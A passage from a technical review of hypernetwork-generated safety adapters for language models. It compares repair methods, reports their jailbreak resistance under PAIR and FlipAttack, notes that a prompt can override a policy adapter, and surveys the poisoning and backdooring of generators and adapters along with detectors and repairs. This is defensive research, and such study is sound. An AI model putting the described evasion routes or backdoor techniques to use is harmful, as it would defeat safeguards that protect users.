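However, an adapter can be far from one particular safe adapter and still be safe. The cautious translator's changes had a cosine of only 0.10 with the true corrections, yet they cut harmful responses from 70% to 30%. The aggressive translator turned every adapter into nearly the same one, which was fairly safe. Evidently, many different weight changes can produce refusals. The near-zero cosine between different fields' corrections explains why copying one field's correction wouldn't reproduce another field's safe adapter, but it doesn't show that every fixed correction fails. The direct test would be to add the law correction to the medical adapter and count the harmful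 answers. It would also help to train the same pair of adapters twice, to see how much two corrections for the same field differ by chance.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give a different reason to doubt fixed projections. They tested whether the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most, in five Llama and Qwen models, were specific to safety. When they kept only the part of a fine-tuning update along these directions, the model retained more of both the mathematics and the harmful behavior it had learned than when they kept a random part of the same size. Removing the part along these directions reduced both. Any training seems to have a large effect along these directions, so a projection can't filter out the harm without also losing usefulness.

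The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a method called SPECTRA. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, rely on earlier findings that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. They take this direction, $r$, from the original aligned model and write it into a layer of the fine-tuned one:

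$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^\top \Pi W$$

The matrix $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful prompts, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to amplify it. In effect, this amplifies any push toward refusal that the layer already produced there. On harmless prompts, that part of the output is mostly small, so there is little to amplify.

On a Gemma 2 model fine-tuned for finance, SPECTRA cut the share of harmful finance requests that succeeded from 71.8% to 7.0%. On a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for finance, that share fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%. False refusals on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions rose by at most 1.3 percentage points on any of the five models tested, while a standard steering vector made the models refuse nearly everything. Resistance to jailbreaks improved unevenly. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 66% to 1% on the Gemma finance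 model, but only from 66% to 43% on a Llama 2 law model. Chhabra and colleagues tuned the settings for each model, which takes more work than running a finished generator.

SPECTRA is compatible with the near-zero cosine because the direction $r$ is the same for every fine-tuned version of a model, while the change to the weights also depends on $W$ and $\Pi$, which differ between versions. NeWTral found something similar in its repaired adapters. Safety corrections in different fields had little in common as weight changes, but the repairs pushed the activations along a shared refusal direction, about six times as far for harmful prompts as for harmless expert questions. *SafeGene* (2026) goes further and proposes a single reusable safety adapter for models that customers keep updating.

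For a company with an aligned model and a few fine-tuned versions, a method like SPECTRA may be enough, and it is much easier to set up than a generator. The case for NeWTral is stronger when the underlying model never learned to refuse, because there may be no working refusal mechanism to amplify.

### Repaired adapters under jailbreaks

NeWTral's developers did test jailbreaks. The figures here come from one of their three judges, Llama Guard 3, and are averages over the seven models:

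| Prompts | Unrepaired adapter | Repaired adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful questions | 67% | 12% |
| JailbreakBench, a fixed set of harmful requests | 67% | 11% |
| PAIR, which rewrites a prompt in response to refusals | 72% | 28% |
| FlipAttack, which disguises the wording of a request | 89% | 33% |

The repair kept much of its effect against two attacks that its training hadn't covered, so it doesn't depend entirely on the surface form of a request. The repaired adapters also answered harmless questions correctly about as often as the unrepaired ones, so they weren't refusing everything. But both attacks still more than doubled the harmful-response rate compared with plain questions, and PAIR's success rate was 36–38% according to the other two judges. The remaining PAIR successes were most common in fields where expert knowledge would make a harmful answer most dangerous.

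## Tests on models and requests unlike the training data

The main reason to build a generator is to use it on targets it wasn't trained on. The meaning of every result so far depends on whether the test held out a prompt, a dataset, a whole subject or an entire model, because these tests differ a lot in difficulty.

### Measuring the cost of novelty

The amortization gap for a single target, $\text{gap}(c)$, is how much worse the generated change is than one optimized separately. For a whole class of targets, it is the average over a distribution $q$:

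$$\text{Gap}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim q}\big[\text{gap}(c)\big]$$

If $p$ is the distribution that the generator trained on, the gap on new targets has two parts:

$$\text{Gap}(q) = \text{Gap}(p) + \big[\text{Gap}(q) - \text{Gap}(p)\big]$$

$\text{Gap}(p)$ is the performance the generator loses even on familiar kinds of target, perhaps because it is too small or trained too briefly. The bracketed term is the additional loss in performance when targets are unfamiliar, and reducing it usually takes training data that looks more like the new targets. Amos's tutorial on amortized optimization also covers semi-amortized methods, which start from the generator's prediction and improve it with a few steps of ordinary optimization. Those steps could shrink both terms, but they need data that someone who downloads a finished adapter doesn't have.

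Few papers on safety generators report enough to calculate the gap, and NeWTral comes closest. On new adapters from familiar fields, its repaired adapters gave harmful responses to 13% of harmful prompts, compared with 1% for adapters trained with safety data from the start, a gap of about 12 percentage points. On the smaller models, Arazzi and colleagues calculate that the repair covers 87.8% of the distance between an unrepaired adapter and its safety-trained counterpart. Compliance2LoRA showed no gap with all its policies turned on. HyperSafe's gap is unknown because Aliev and colleagues don't report the performance of the side networks they trained separately as teachers.

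Sometimes it is more useful to compare a generator with a different method. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a document generator called CLIK as a way to amortize the training run each document would otherwise need. CLIK answered questions about documents better than earlier generators did, but worse than the same model with the document in its prompt. Someone choosing between a generator and a prompt would care more about this shortfall than about an amortization gap. Strictly, the two differ because reading a document is not the same as training on it.

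The time saved by accepting the gap can be modest. On Qwen2.5-7B, NeWTral took 565 seconds to repair one adapter, while training an adapter with a safety term took 1,033 seconds. The aggressive translator alone took 3.3 seconds, so the cautious translator's many small steps presumably take up nearly all of the repair time. If each of the 64 safe teacher adapters also took about 1,033 seconds to train, the time saved would make up for that training only after about 140 repairs. On a 70-billion-parameter model, training an adapter with a safety term took 9,418 seconds, so a generator may save more time there.

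New targets can differ from the generator's training data in at least four ways. A customer may want a combination of policies that appear only separately in that data. A model may come from a domain missing from the data. Someone else may have made the adapter, using settings that the generator's developers didn't choose. The base model may also be new.

### New combinations of known policies

Pathmanathan and Huang tested three of the 238 policy masks that Compliance2LoRA never trained on. Each mask turns off a different pair of the misinformation, privacy and sexual content policies.

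For each pair of policies, a judge model counted the answers whose reasoning discussed each of the three policies, first with every policy on and then with the pair off. On the 7B model, turning off the misinformation and privacy policies cut the number of answers discussing misinformation from 266 to 61 and privacy from 172 to 81. The number discussing sexual content, whose policy was still on, barely changed (97 to 100).

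The same test is possible with policies in the prompt, or with a model trained separately for each set of policies. These are the ranges over all three pairs and both models, calculated from the paper's counts:

| Method | Fall in mentions of the two policies that were off | Change in mentions of the policy that was still on |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance2LoRA | 32–77% | −20% to +35% |
| Policies in the prompt | 31–62% | −37% to +64% |
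| Separately trained models | 6–68% | −48% to +49% |

The generator did at least as well as the alternatives on combinations absent from its training data, but the separately trained models were weak baselines. One 1.5B model, trained without the policies on privacy and sexual content, still discussed privacy in 87 answers, compared with 93 for the model trained on all the policies.

The changes in the policy left on are harder to interpret. Compliance2LoRA's largest rise and largest fall both came from turning off privacy and sexual content. Mentions of misinformation rose from 266 to 359 on the 7B model and fell from 173 to 138 on the 1.5B model. The design could explain a rise, since removing two policies gives the others more weight in the summary, but it doesn't explain the fall. A fall is more worrying, because a customer who turned off two policies might lose some of the protection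 from a third.

All of these figures measure what the model reasoned about, and the paper gives no safety rates for pairs. The test is also fairly easy, because each of the three masks differs by a single switch from masks used in training. A mask with four policies off would differ from every training mask by at least three switches. Pathmanathan and Huang never gave the generator a policy text it hadn't trained on. HyperSteer's developers did test it on new written targets, where it scored 14–20% lower than prompting.

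### New domains

In NeWTral's main tests, the adapters were new but their fields weren't. Arazzi and colleagues therefore retrained the translator three times, leaving out academic subjects, biomedicine or chemistry, and repaired adapters from the missing field. The table shows how much the results changed compared with a translator trained on all eight fields, in percentage points averaged over the three:

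| Model | Similarity to the unrepaired adapter's answers | Harmful responses (Llama Guard 3) | Harmful responses (SecureBreak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | +2.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.4 | +2.9 | −2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.4 | +5.1 | +4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.6 | +6.7 | +6.9 |

Between 56% and 88% of harmful prompts succeeded on the unrepaired adapters in these fields, so an increase of 0.7 to 6.7 points leaves most of the repair in place. But Llama-3.1-8B's average success rate after repair was only 7.2% across all eight fields, so another 6.7 points could nearly double it. The two judges' results differ even in the direction of the change for Qwen, which suggests that differences of two or three points mean little.

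This test departs only partly from the training data, because medicine stayed in when biomedicine was left out. More importantly, Arazzi and colleagues made every adapter themselves, at the same rank and learning rate, and used the same safety dataset for every safe version. The translator was therefore tested on a new field, but not on adapters made by other people.

HyperSafe's main tests are also easier than a new domain. Each held-out dataset usually had close relatives in training. When Alpaca was the test, for instance, six other sets of general instructions remained. Aliev and colleagues ran a harder test on LLaMA-3-8B by removing whole categories and measuring the results on the same four held-out tasks:

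| Category removed | Training datasets left | Task accuracy | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 61.6% | 0.05% |
| Dialogue and chat | 16 | 61.4% | 0.05% |
| Mathematics and code | 15 | 61.3% | 0.08% |
| Question answering and reading | 15 | 61.0% | 0.15% |
| Instruction following | 12 | 61.4% | 4.88% |

The generator did not need most categories of its training data. It handled BoolQ, a reading test, almost as well when trained without any reading tasks. But without instruction-following data, harmful responses rose about a hundredfold while task accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the increase. The harmful response rate was still well below the roughly 21% that these four models averaged before the repair.

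It isn't clear that instruction following matters more than the other categories. Removing it took away six datasets, while removing any other category took away two or three. In a separate experiment, Aliev and colleagues found that HyperSafe held up with as many as four datasets removed but got sharply worse after that. The 4.88% could therefore come from the missing category, from having only 12 datasets, or from both. Removing six datasets of mixed types would help to separate these explanations. The category could plausibly matter because some of the models fine-tuned on general instructions had lost their refusals most severely, so a generator trained without them is trained on fewer badly damaged models.

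In either case, the variety of the training data seems to matter a lot. Zhong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with CLIK, which answered questions better when trained on general web text than when trained on question-answering datasets.

### Adapters made by strangers

In the hardest test of a safety generator so far, Arazzi and colleagues used 14 adapters downloaded from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for AI models. Some did ordinary jobs such as correcting scanned text. Others were deliberately harmful, including one that gave risky financial advice and five made to remove refusals.

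Over 1,000 misuse prompts, the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. The coherence condition is there because an adapter that produces gibberish would otherwise count as safe. Twelve adapters improved and two got worse, by 4 and 6 points. The results for individual adapters were very uneven:

| Adapter | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
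| Risky financial advice | 63% | 16% |
| Refusal removal (first example) | 80% | 42% |
| Refusal removal (second example) | 78% | 58% |
| Correction of scanned text | 80% | 58% |
| Code, for Gemma 2 9B | 69% | 49% |
| Fictional characters | 56% | 38% |

The average also hides changes in both directions. Judged on harm alone, 207 answers went from harmful to safe and 61 went from safe to harmful. About 514 of the 1,000 answers were harmful before the repair, so NeWTral made 40% of those safe and about one in eight of the rest harmful. Some of these changes may be due to chance if the models answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Running the unrepaired adapters twice would show how many. Arazzi and colleagues advise against relying on the repair where every prompt has to get a safe answer.

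NeWTral removed about 80% of harmful responses in the laboratory tests, but 29% on the public adapters. Part of the difference arises because NeWTral has a separate translator for each shape of LoRA matrix, and all of its training adapters had rank 32. It leaves matrices of any other rank unchanged because no translator fits them. Other ranks are common (Aliev and colleagues used 16 for their fine-tuned models), so a user could easily run the repair, get no error and end up with the same unsafe adapter.

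Arazzi and colleagues deal with this by converting the adapter first. They calculate the closest rank-32 version of its update, using a standard method called singular value decomposition:

$$BA \approx U_{32}\,\Sigma_{32}\,V_{32}^\top$$

The conversion keeps only the 32 directions in which the adapter changes the layer most, then splits the result into a new $B$ and $A$ of the right shape. On a rank-64 adapter that removes refusals, the repair did nothing without the conversion but cut harmful answers by 20 points with it. This was the only adapter available to test with a rank other than 32. In the two adapters that got worse, a large fraction of the matrices had not been translated.

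The table gives reason to doubt Arazzi and colleagues' conclusion that shape is the main limit on where NeWTral works and that differences in how people train their adapters are less important. The coding adapter had rank 32 and was made for Gemma 2 9B, a model on which the laboratory repairs left only 6% harmful responses by Llama Guard's count, but its rate after repair was 49%. Something other than rank must be responsible, and the training recipe is an obvious candidate. NeWTral translates $A$ and $B$ separately, and many different pairs give the same product $BA$. Two adapters with identical behavior can therefore give the translator very different inputs if they were trained with different starting weights or learning rates. Converting the rank could add to this problem, since it produces a pair that no training run would have produced.

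The comparison with the laboratory results isn't entirely fair to NeWTral. The prompts were different, and Arazzi and colleagues applied the five refusal-removal adapters, which were meant for chat models, to base models that had never learned to refuse. The results for those adapters therefore don't show how the repair would work on the chat models people use them with.

These tests also don't show whether the public adapters kept their skills. On 264 harmless prompts, 6.1% of answers were empty or garbled both before and after the repair, and the average answer grew from 46 words to 50. Nobody checked whether the answers were right. Length and fluency are weak evidence of retained skill, because in the laboratory the aggressive translator had produced fluent adapters that lost 23 points of accuracy.

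### New base models

No safety generator described here can repair a model from a family it didn't train on. The immediate reason is that the models' layers differ in size. HyperSafe's fingerprint has 4,096 numbers per layer for LLaMA-3-8B and 3,584 for Qwen2-7B, so a generator built for LLaMA's fingerprint can't take Qwen's as input, and its output wouldn't fit Qwen's layers. Padding the fingerprints to equal length wouldn't solve the deeper problem. Each model develops its own internal directions in training, so position 200 in one model's activations is unrelated to position 200 in another's.

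NeWTral's results on seven models therefore come from seven translators. They show that the method works on several model families, but each new model needs its own collection of safe and unsafe adapter pairs. This is true even within a family, since Arazzi and colleagues state that using NeWTral on a chat model would require new pairs made for that model.

*Internalizer*, from October 2026, describes the most serious attempt to get around this. Its generator turns documents into adapters, and at least about 90% of its parameters are in a trunk shared across models. Each target model has its own thin entry and exit layers. The entry layer projects the model's activations into a list of 8,192 numbers, which is longer than any target's own list so that this step doesn't have to discard anything. The trunk compresses the list to 1,536 numbers and does the difficult processing, and the exit layer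 converts the result to the sizes the target needs.

Two other choices make sharing possible. First, the trunk identifies a layer by its relative depth, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last, so it can treat the middle of a 24-layer model like the middle of a 93-layer one. Second, the adapters change only each layer's feed-forward parts, which have the same structure in nearly all modern language models.

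The developers trained the trunk on five small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, then moved it to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion. They tested how much the trunk contributed in a small experiment with 64-token documents. When they froze the trunk and trained only new entry and exit layers, the large model learned to predict over 90% of a document's tokens correctly from the adapter. With a generator trained from scratch for the same number of steps, it stayed below 75%. Most of what the trunk had learned on small models was evidently useful on one about a hundred times larger.

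This reduces the compute needed to support a new base model, but porting the full version still took 64 high-end GPUs about three days, or roughly 4,600 GPU-hours, and required running the large model throughout. A company whose supplier releases a new model would still have to wait for somebody to fit new layers to it. PorTAL, another 2026 system that the paper summarizes, has a similar design. Refitting only its thin layers recovers about 98% of the benefit of training from scratch, though each task needs a separate training run.

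The Internalizer also did worse on documents longer than the 4,096-token maximum in its training data. Up to that length, the adapted model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 63.4% for the original model. Both models could see the true preceding text, which makes this easier than reciting the document. At 8,192 tokens, the adapted model's advantage had almost vanished. At 16,384, its accuracy fell to 22–25%, far below the original model's 59–68%. The generator makes a separate block of weights for each chunk of a document and adds the blocks together without scaling them down, so 32 chunks probably change the model much more than the 8 it trained on.

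None of these tests involved safety. A safety generator with the same design might work well on a short policy, have no effect when the policy is twice as long as any in its training data, and break the model when the policy is four times as long. The last failure would be easy to notice.

### Facts that a generated adapter can't override

A request can also be unfamiliar because it contradicts what the target model has already learned. In *The Override Gap*, Cheng, Shi and Li (2026) tested Doc-to-LoRA, Sakana AI's generator for turning documents into adapters, on documents that state falsehoods, such as that the capital of the UK has moved to Birmingham. When a document described invented companies and people, Gemma-2B answered 96.7% of questions about it correctly using the adapter. When a document contradicted very well-known facts, the model gave the document's answer only 46.4% of the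 time.

They explain this as a contest between two margins. $\Delta^{prior}$ is how strongly the original model prefers its own answer, measured as the difference between its raw scores for the two answers. $\Delta^{lora}$ is how far the adapter shifts that difference toward the document's answer. The model gives the document's answer only if

$$\Delta^{lora} > \Delta^{prior}$$

Cheng and colleagues argue that Doc-to-LoRA's adapter shifts the scores by about the same amount for every document, while the model's preference for its own answer grows with how often it saw the fact in training. Suppose the shift is 4. If the model prefers its own answer by 1, the document's answer leads by 3. If the model prefers "London" to the document's "Birmingham" by 6, "London" still leads by 2. Doc-to-LoRA was trained on documents that didn't contradict what the model already knew, so training did not teach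 it to make stronger adapters for facts that are harder to displace.

The evidence fits this fairly well. Across 194 questions sorted by how likely the original model was to give the true answer, success on Gemma-2B fell from 68% for the weakest facts to 16% for the strongest. On Mistral-7B, success was 55–59% for most of the range and dropped to 19% for the strongest facts, although that group had only 16 questions.

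If the adapter is simply too weak, making it stronger should help. In the example above, multiplying the shift of 4 by 1.75 gives 7, which is enough to displace "London". Cheng and colleagues tried two versions of this. One multiplies the adapter by 1.75 in the quarter of layers where it is already largest. The other asks the original model the question first, and applies a boost of 2 to a third of the layers only if it answers confidently. The scores for Gemma-2B are percentages of questions answered as the document says:

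| Adapter | New facts | Contradicts a lightly held fact | Contradicts a moderately held fact | Contradicts a deeply held fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As generated | 96.7 | 57.8 | 55.7 | 46.4 |
| Boosted | 95.5 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 60.9 |
| Boosted only if the model is confident | 97.1 | 78.1 | 83.6 | 71.0 |

On Qwen-4B, whose adapters were about a quarter as large, a boost of 3 raised the success rate across all the contradictions from 35.6% to 74.7%, so the adapters apparently already contained the correct information before the boost. Several contradictions at once were harder. When one document contained three, the original adapters overrode 3 of 18 facts and the boosted adapters overrode 8.

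Boosting made one model less accurate on questions unrelated to the documents. Gemma-2B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 31.5% without an adapter to 20.2% with the selective boost, while Mistral-7B's didn't fall. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by turning the adapter off for any question that shares no significant words with the document. This fix would work poorly for safety, because a request for a nerve agent recipe may share no significant words with the policy that forbids it.

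#### When the prompt disagrees as well

*Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) added a third source of information. Its October 2026 benchmark, TRCBench, has 3,268 questions that Qwen3-8B answers correctly by itself. For each question, the researchers put one false answer in the prompt and a different false answer in an adapter from SHINE, another document generator. The model followed the prompt in 57.1% of cases, the adapter in 27.2% and its own knowledge in 8.75%. The remaining answers matched none of the three.

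When the two false statements were swapped, so that the prompt contained the other one, the model still followed the prompt in 71% of the cases in which it had done so before. The position of a statement therefore mattered more than its content.

In this experiment, the model gave the adapter's answer about three times as often as its own, which looks better than Doc-to-LoRA's results. But the generators and questions differ, and the prompt also contradicted what the model knew, which may have made the model less likely to keep its own answer. In both papers, the model kept its own answer mainly where it was most confident. Zheng and colleagues also found that a steering vector could shift the model toward the adapter's answer or the prompt's, so the preference for the prompt may be adjustable.

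#### What this would mean for safety

If refusals behave like facts, a generator would work worst on the models most inclined to comply. An adapter of roughly constant strength could restore refusals in a model that slightly prefers to comply, but fail in one that strongly prefers to. The average result over many models or prompts could still look good.

If the model follows the prompt about twice as often as a policy adapter when they disagree, a user could often get around the policy by arguing against it in the prompt. A provider might have chosen the adapter over a written instruction because users can't edit an adapter, but they wouldn't need to edit it.

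Compliance2LoRA's results may show the same effect, in a harmless direction. Turning off the violence policy made the model discuss that policy less, but its answers stayed about as safe. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute this to the original model's training to refuse violent requests, which the adapter didn't undo.

There are also good reasons to think that the problem would be smaller for safety generators. Cheng and colleagues trace it to training data without contradictions, whereas Compliance2LoRA trained its generator on harmful requests that the target model might otherwise have answered, so the generator had to learn adapters strong enough to change the outcome. HyperSafe doesn't need to override the main model's tendency to comply, because its side network blocks a prompt before the main model answers. NeWTral's results show no obvious sign of the pattern. By Llama Guard's count,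 Qwen2.5-72B had the lowest harmful-response rate of the seven models before repair, at 60%, and one of the highest afterwards, at 19%. But these rates don't measure how strongly a model prefers to comply with each request. A direct test would rank harmful requests by the strength of that preference in the unrepaired model and check whether the repair fails mostly on the highest-ranked requests.

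## Evidence on poisoned generators

A generator can fail by accident on an unfamiliar target, but it could also fail because somebody tampered with it. Attackers would have good reason to tamper with a safety generator, since its users would trust its output and add it to many models. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a poisoning test on a generator of language-model adapters. The evidence comes from an older study of image classifiers, experiments on poisoned language models, and attempts to detect or repair backdoored adapters trained in the ordinary way.

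### Where tampering could enter

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list four kinds of access that an attacker on fine-tuning may have. The attacker may be able to alter the training data, edit the model's weights, publish a malicious adapter, or upload data to a company's fine-tuning service. A generator adds to this list because it has training data and weights of its own, and because it turns some input into new weights whenever it runs. The table shows who controls each part of three safety generators:

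| Entry point | Compliance2LoRA | HyperSafe | NeWTral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Prompts from a public dataset, with answers from the target model | Public datasets, and side networks that the developers trained on them | Public datasets, and adapter pairs that the developers trained on them |
| Labels or safety data | The public dataset's label for each type of harm | BeaverTails, a public collection | PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection |
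| Frozen encoder | An existing text encoder | None | None |
| Conditioning input | Policy texts and switches, which the provider controls | The fine-tuned model, from whoever made it, and calibration prompts, from the user | An adapter, usually from a stranger |
| Generator's weights | Whoever trains the generator | Whoever trains the generator | A publisher who offers them for download |

All three use public data, but tampering with that data would affect them differently. Compliance2LoRA takes only prompts and labels from its public dataset. The target model writes the answers, so someone who altered the dataset couldn't directly dictate what the generator learns to produce. HyperSafe's side networks learn what counts as harmful from BeaverTails, so a systematic error in that dataset would pass into all of them and then into the generator. The model that judged HyperSafe's answers comes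 from the same project as BeaverTails, so the tests might not have revealed such an error.

One bad dataset could also matter more to a generator than to an ordinary model. HyperSafe's generator has only 18 training examples, each made up of a whole dataset and the side network trained on it, so one bad dataset would be 5.6% of the total. For NeWTral, which has 64 pairs, it would be 1.6%. But every safe adapter in those pairs learned its refusals from the same safety dataset, so tampering with that dataset would affect all 64 pairs.

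The frozen encoder is probably the least worrying entry point for an attack on Compliance2LoRA, because it processes only a small, fixed set of policy texts, and a provider could compute their embeddings once and store them. The encoder is a greater concern in a system like UnHype, where it processes every prompt.

The systems differ most in who controls the conditioning input. A customer's prompts never reach Compliance2LoRA's generator. NeWTral takes its input from the strangers whose adapters it is meant to repair, and Arazzi and colleagues assume that those strangers haven't designed their adapters to get past it. Wen and colleagues built an agent system in which another AI model writes the criticism that becomes the next adapter, and no person has to approve it. They point out that developers can store and edit such adapters as plain text. This would help a reviewer, but reading the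 text wouldn't reveal how a tampered generator responds to it.

The last entry point for an attacker is the generator's own file. Training NeWTral requires paired adapters, so most users would have to download a finished translator. Arazzi and colleagues acknowledge that these users would depend on the community for the translator, as they do for adapters. The translator would then have the same supply-chain problem as the adapters it repairs. A digital signature would show who published the file, but not whether its training data was clean.

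Checking only one of these points is unlikely to be enough. Li and colleagues found that defenses built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. They also found that some published attacks failed on newer or smaller models. Attack results depend heavily on the model, so the results below are only a rough guide to what would happen with a generator.

### The federated precedent

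In federated learning, many participants train a system together without sharing their data. *How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?* (Lai, Phan and colleagues, 2022) found that a few compromised participants out of 100 could pass a backdoor through a shared hypernetwork into other participants' image classifiers. The defenses tested didn't reliably prevent this.

In the study, participants sent updates to the hypernetwork throughout its training, and the server couldn't see the data behind them. The developer of a language-model safety generator normally trains it alone, on data it can inspect, so an attacker would need another way to poison it. The federated hypernetwork also wrote all the weights of a small classifier, whereas a safety generator usually makes a limited change to a large frozen model. The study is still good evidence that a shared generator can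 pass hidden behavior to people who had no contact with the attacker. It would apply much more directly if several companies pooled their updates to train one safety generator.

### How much poisoned data it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large amount of clean data would dilute a small amount of poison. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a certain phrase.

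With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and the largest models trained on 260 billion, so the poisoned share was tiny:

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

With 100 documents, the backdoor didn't work.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers train safety generators. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. For adapters, larger models may need even fewer poisoned examples. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found that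 it took fewer poisoned examples to backdoor a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

These experiments used simple backdoors. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behavior needs more poisoned examples, and whether a backdoor from early training would survive later safety training. Further training on clean data did gradually weaken one of their backdoors. A poisoned generator would have to learn the more complicated behavior of writing faulty adapters for some inputs and good ones for the rest.

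The figure of 250 doesn't carry over to HyperSafe or NeWTral, since both have fewer training examples than that and each example is a whole trained network. A generator with so few examples might average out one odd teacher, as NeWTral's aggressive translator averaged away the differences between fields. But generators are ordinary neural networks trained in the ordinary way, so it would be surprising if they were immune to poisoning. Their developers therefore can't rely on a low percentage of untrusted data to keep a generator safe.

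### Finding a backdoor in an adapter

A poisoned generator would harm users through the adapters it produces, so it matters how well defenders can check a single adapter.

#### Reading the weights

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, check adapters without running the model. They look at the changes an adapter makes to four attention matrices in one layer. Each change is a sum of separate directions, and each direction has a strength, its singular value $\sigma$. One of their measures is the share of the total that belongs to the strongest direction:

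$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots + \sigma_r}$$

$E$ is 0.8 if the strengths are 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 if they are 4, 3 and 3. A backdoor often ties one trigger to one response, so it tends to concentrate the change in a few directions. The detector uses five measures for each of the four matrices, and a simple classifier combines the 20 numbers into a score.

The detector made no mistakes in tests on three model families, with 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters each. However, the test backdoors used the same two kinds of trigger as the calibration backdoors. The detector also needs 500 labeled adapters for every new model family, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about it. Fifty clean adapters are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because zero false alarms in 50 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. That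 rate would mean thousands of false alarms on a hub with 100,000 clean adapters.

Generated adapters may be harder to check this way. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters from two document generators, Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, with ordinary fine-tuned adapters. The generated adapters were more concentrated in a few directions, which the detector treats as a sign of a backdoor. A detector calibrated on fine-tuned adapters might therefore flag clean generated ones. However, adapters generated from different documents resembled one another more than fine-tuned ones did, so a faulty adapter might stand out when compared with the generator's other outputs.

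Lelle's results also suggest that checks on weights need recalibrating often. On adapters for the 1.5B Qwen model, one measure of how unevenly the changes were spread across the model perfectly separated clean adapters from backdoored ones. On the 7B model, the same measure ranked a backdoored adapter above a clean one only 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, though this test had only four clean adapters. A threshold that Lelle set on rank-16 adapters missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32, the rank that Compliance2LoRA generates.

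#### Watching the behavior

Lelle's other detector runs the adapted model on prompts with various phrases added and looks for unusual changes in the model's answers. When some of the phrases shared words with the trigger, it perfectly separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones in the 34-adapter calibration set. When none did, it still caught 83–87% of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms, and its threshold worked on the 7B model without adjustment. However, one of its two measures failed completely with a different style of trigger. Behavioral checks seem to carry over between models better than weight checks, but they depend on a lucky or well-informed choice of phrases.

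Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, had a language model act as the reviewer. The reviewer received a short brief on what an update was supposed to change, and a one-page summary of what it did change. The backdoor made a small coding model, Gemma 3 270M, write code that contacted the wrong web address. Bulut compared a summary of the changes in the weights with a summary of the changes in the model's outputs on six ordinary tasks:

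| What the reviewer read | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the weights | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 |
| Changes in the outputs | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 |

False alarms were rare. With the weight summary, the reviewer flagged 7 of 320 clean full fine-tunes and no clean adapters. With the output summary, it flagged 1 of 160 clean full fine-tunes and 1 of 48 clean adapters.

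The complete failure on adapters was partly due to the weight summary. These adapters changed only the attention matrices, but half of the summary covers a different part of the model, so that half was blank. A better summary might improve the result.

The output summary succeeded even though the six tasks didn't contain the trigger. It listed the words that the update had made more likely, including words that the model didn't write. Apparently the backdoor slightly raised the probability of the wrong address even when it was inactive. A tester who looks only at finished answers would miss this increase, but checking word probabilities may reveal some backdoors without triggering them. The evidence covers one main kind of backdoor in a very small model, and Bulut didn't test the method against an attacker who knew about it. With the weight summary, the reviewer also missed all 12 backdoors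 that changed a single character of the address.

Bulut's use of a brief would suit safety generators. When the brief said the change of address was intended, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored models. For a policy adapter, the policy text could serve as the brief, and the reviewer could look for effects the policy doesn't call for.

None of these detectors covers every kind of safety intervention. HyperSafe generates a small network rather than an adapter, and HyperSteer generates a single vector, so the measures based on LoRA matrices don't apply to either.

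### Repairing a backdoored adapter

Repair works less well than detection. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trusted base model and finds the direction in its activations associated with refusal. It finds the refusal direction again with the suspect adapter attached, where backdoors tend to shift it. While the adapted model answers, the patch pushes its activations mainly along the trusted model's direction. The method doesn't require knowing the trigger.

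The tests covered five kinds of backdoor that made a model answer harmful requests. On average, the patch reduced the share of triggered requests that succeeded from 74–78% to 39–50%, depending on the model. It also lowered accuracy on math problems by about two percentage points. Further training on clean data, the obvious alternative, had almost no effect on the backdoors. The patch is useful as an extra layer of defense, but an adapter whose trigger still works 40% of the time should not be deployed.

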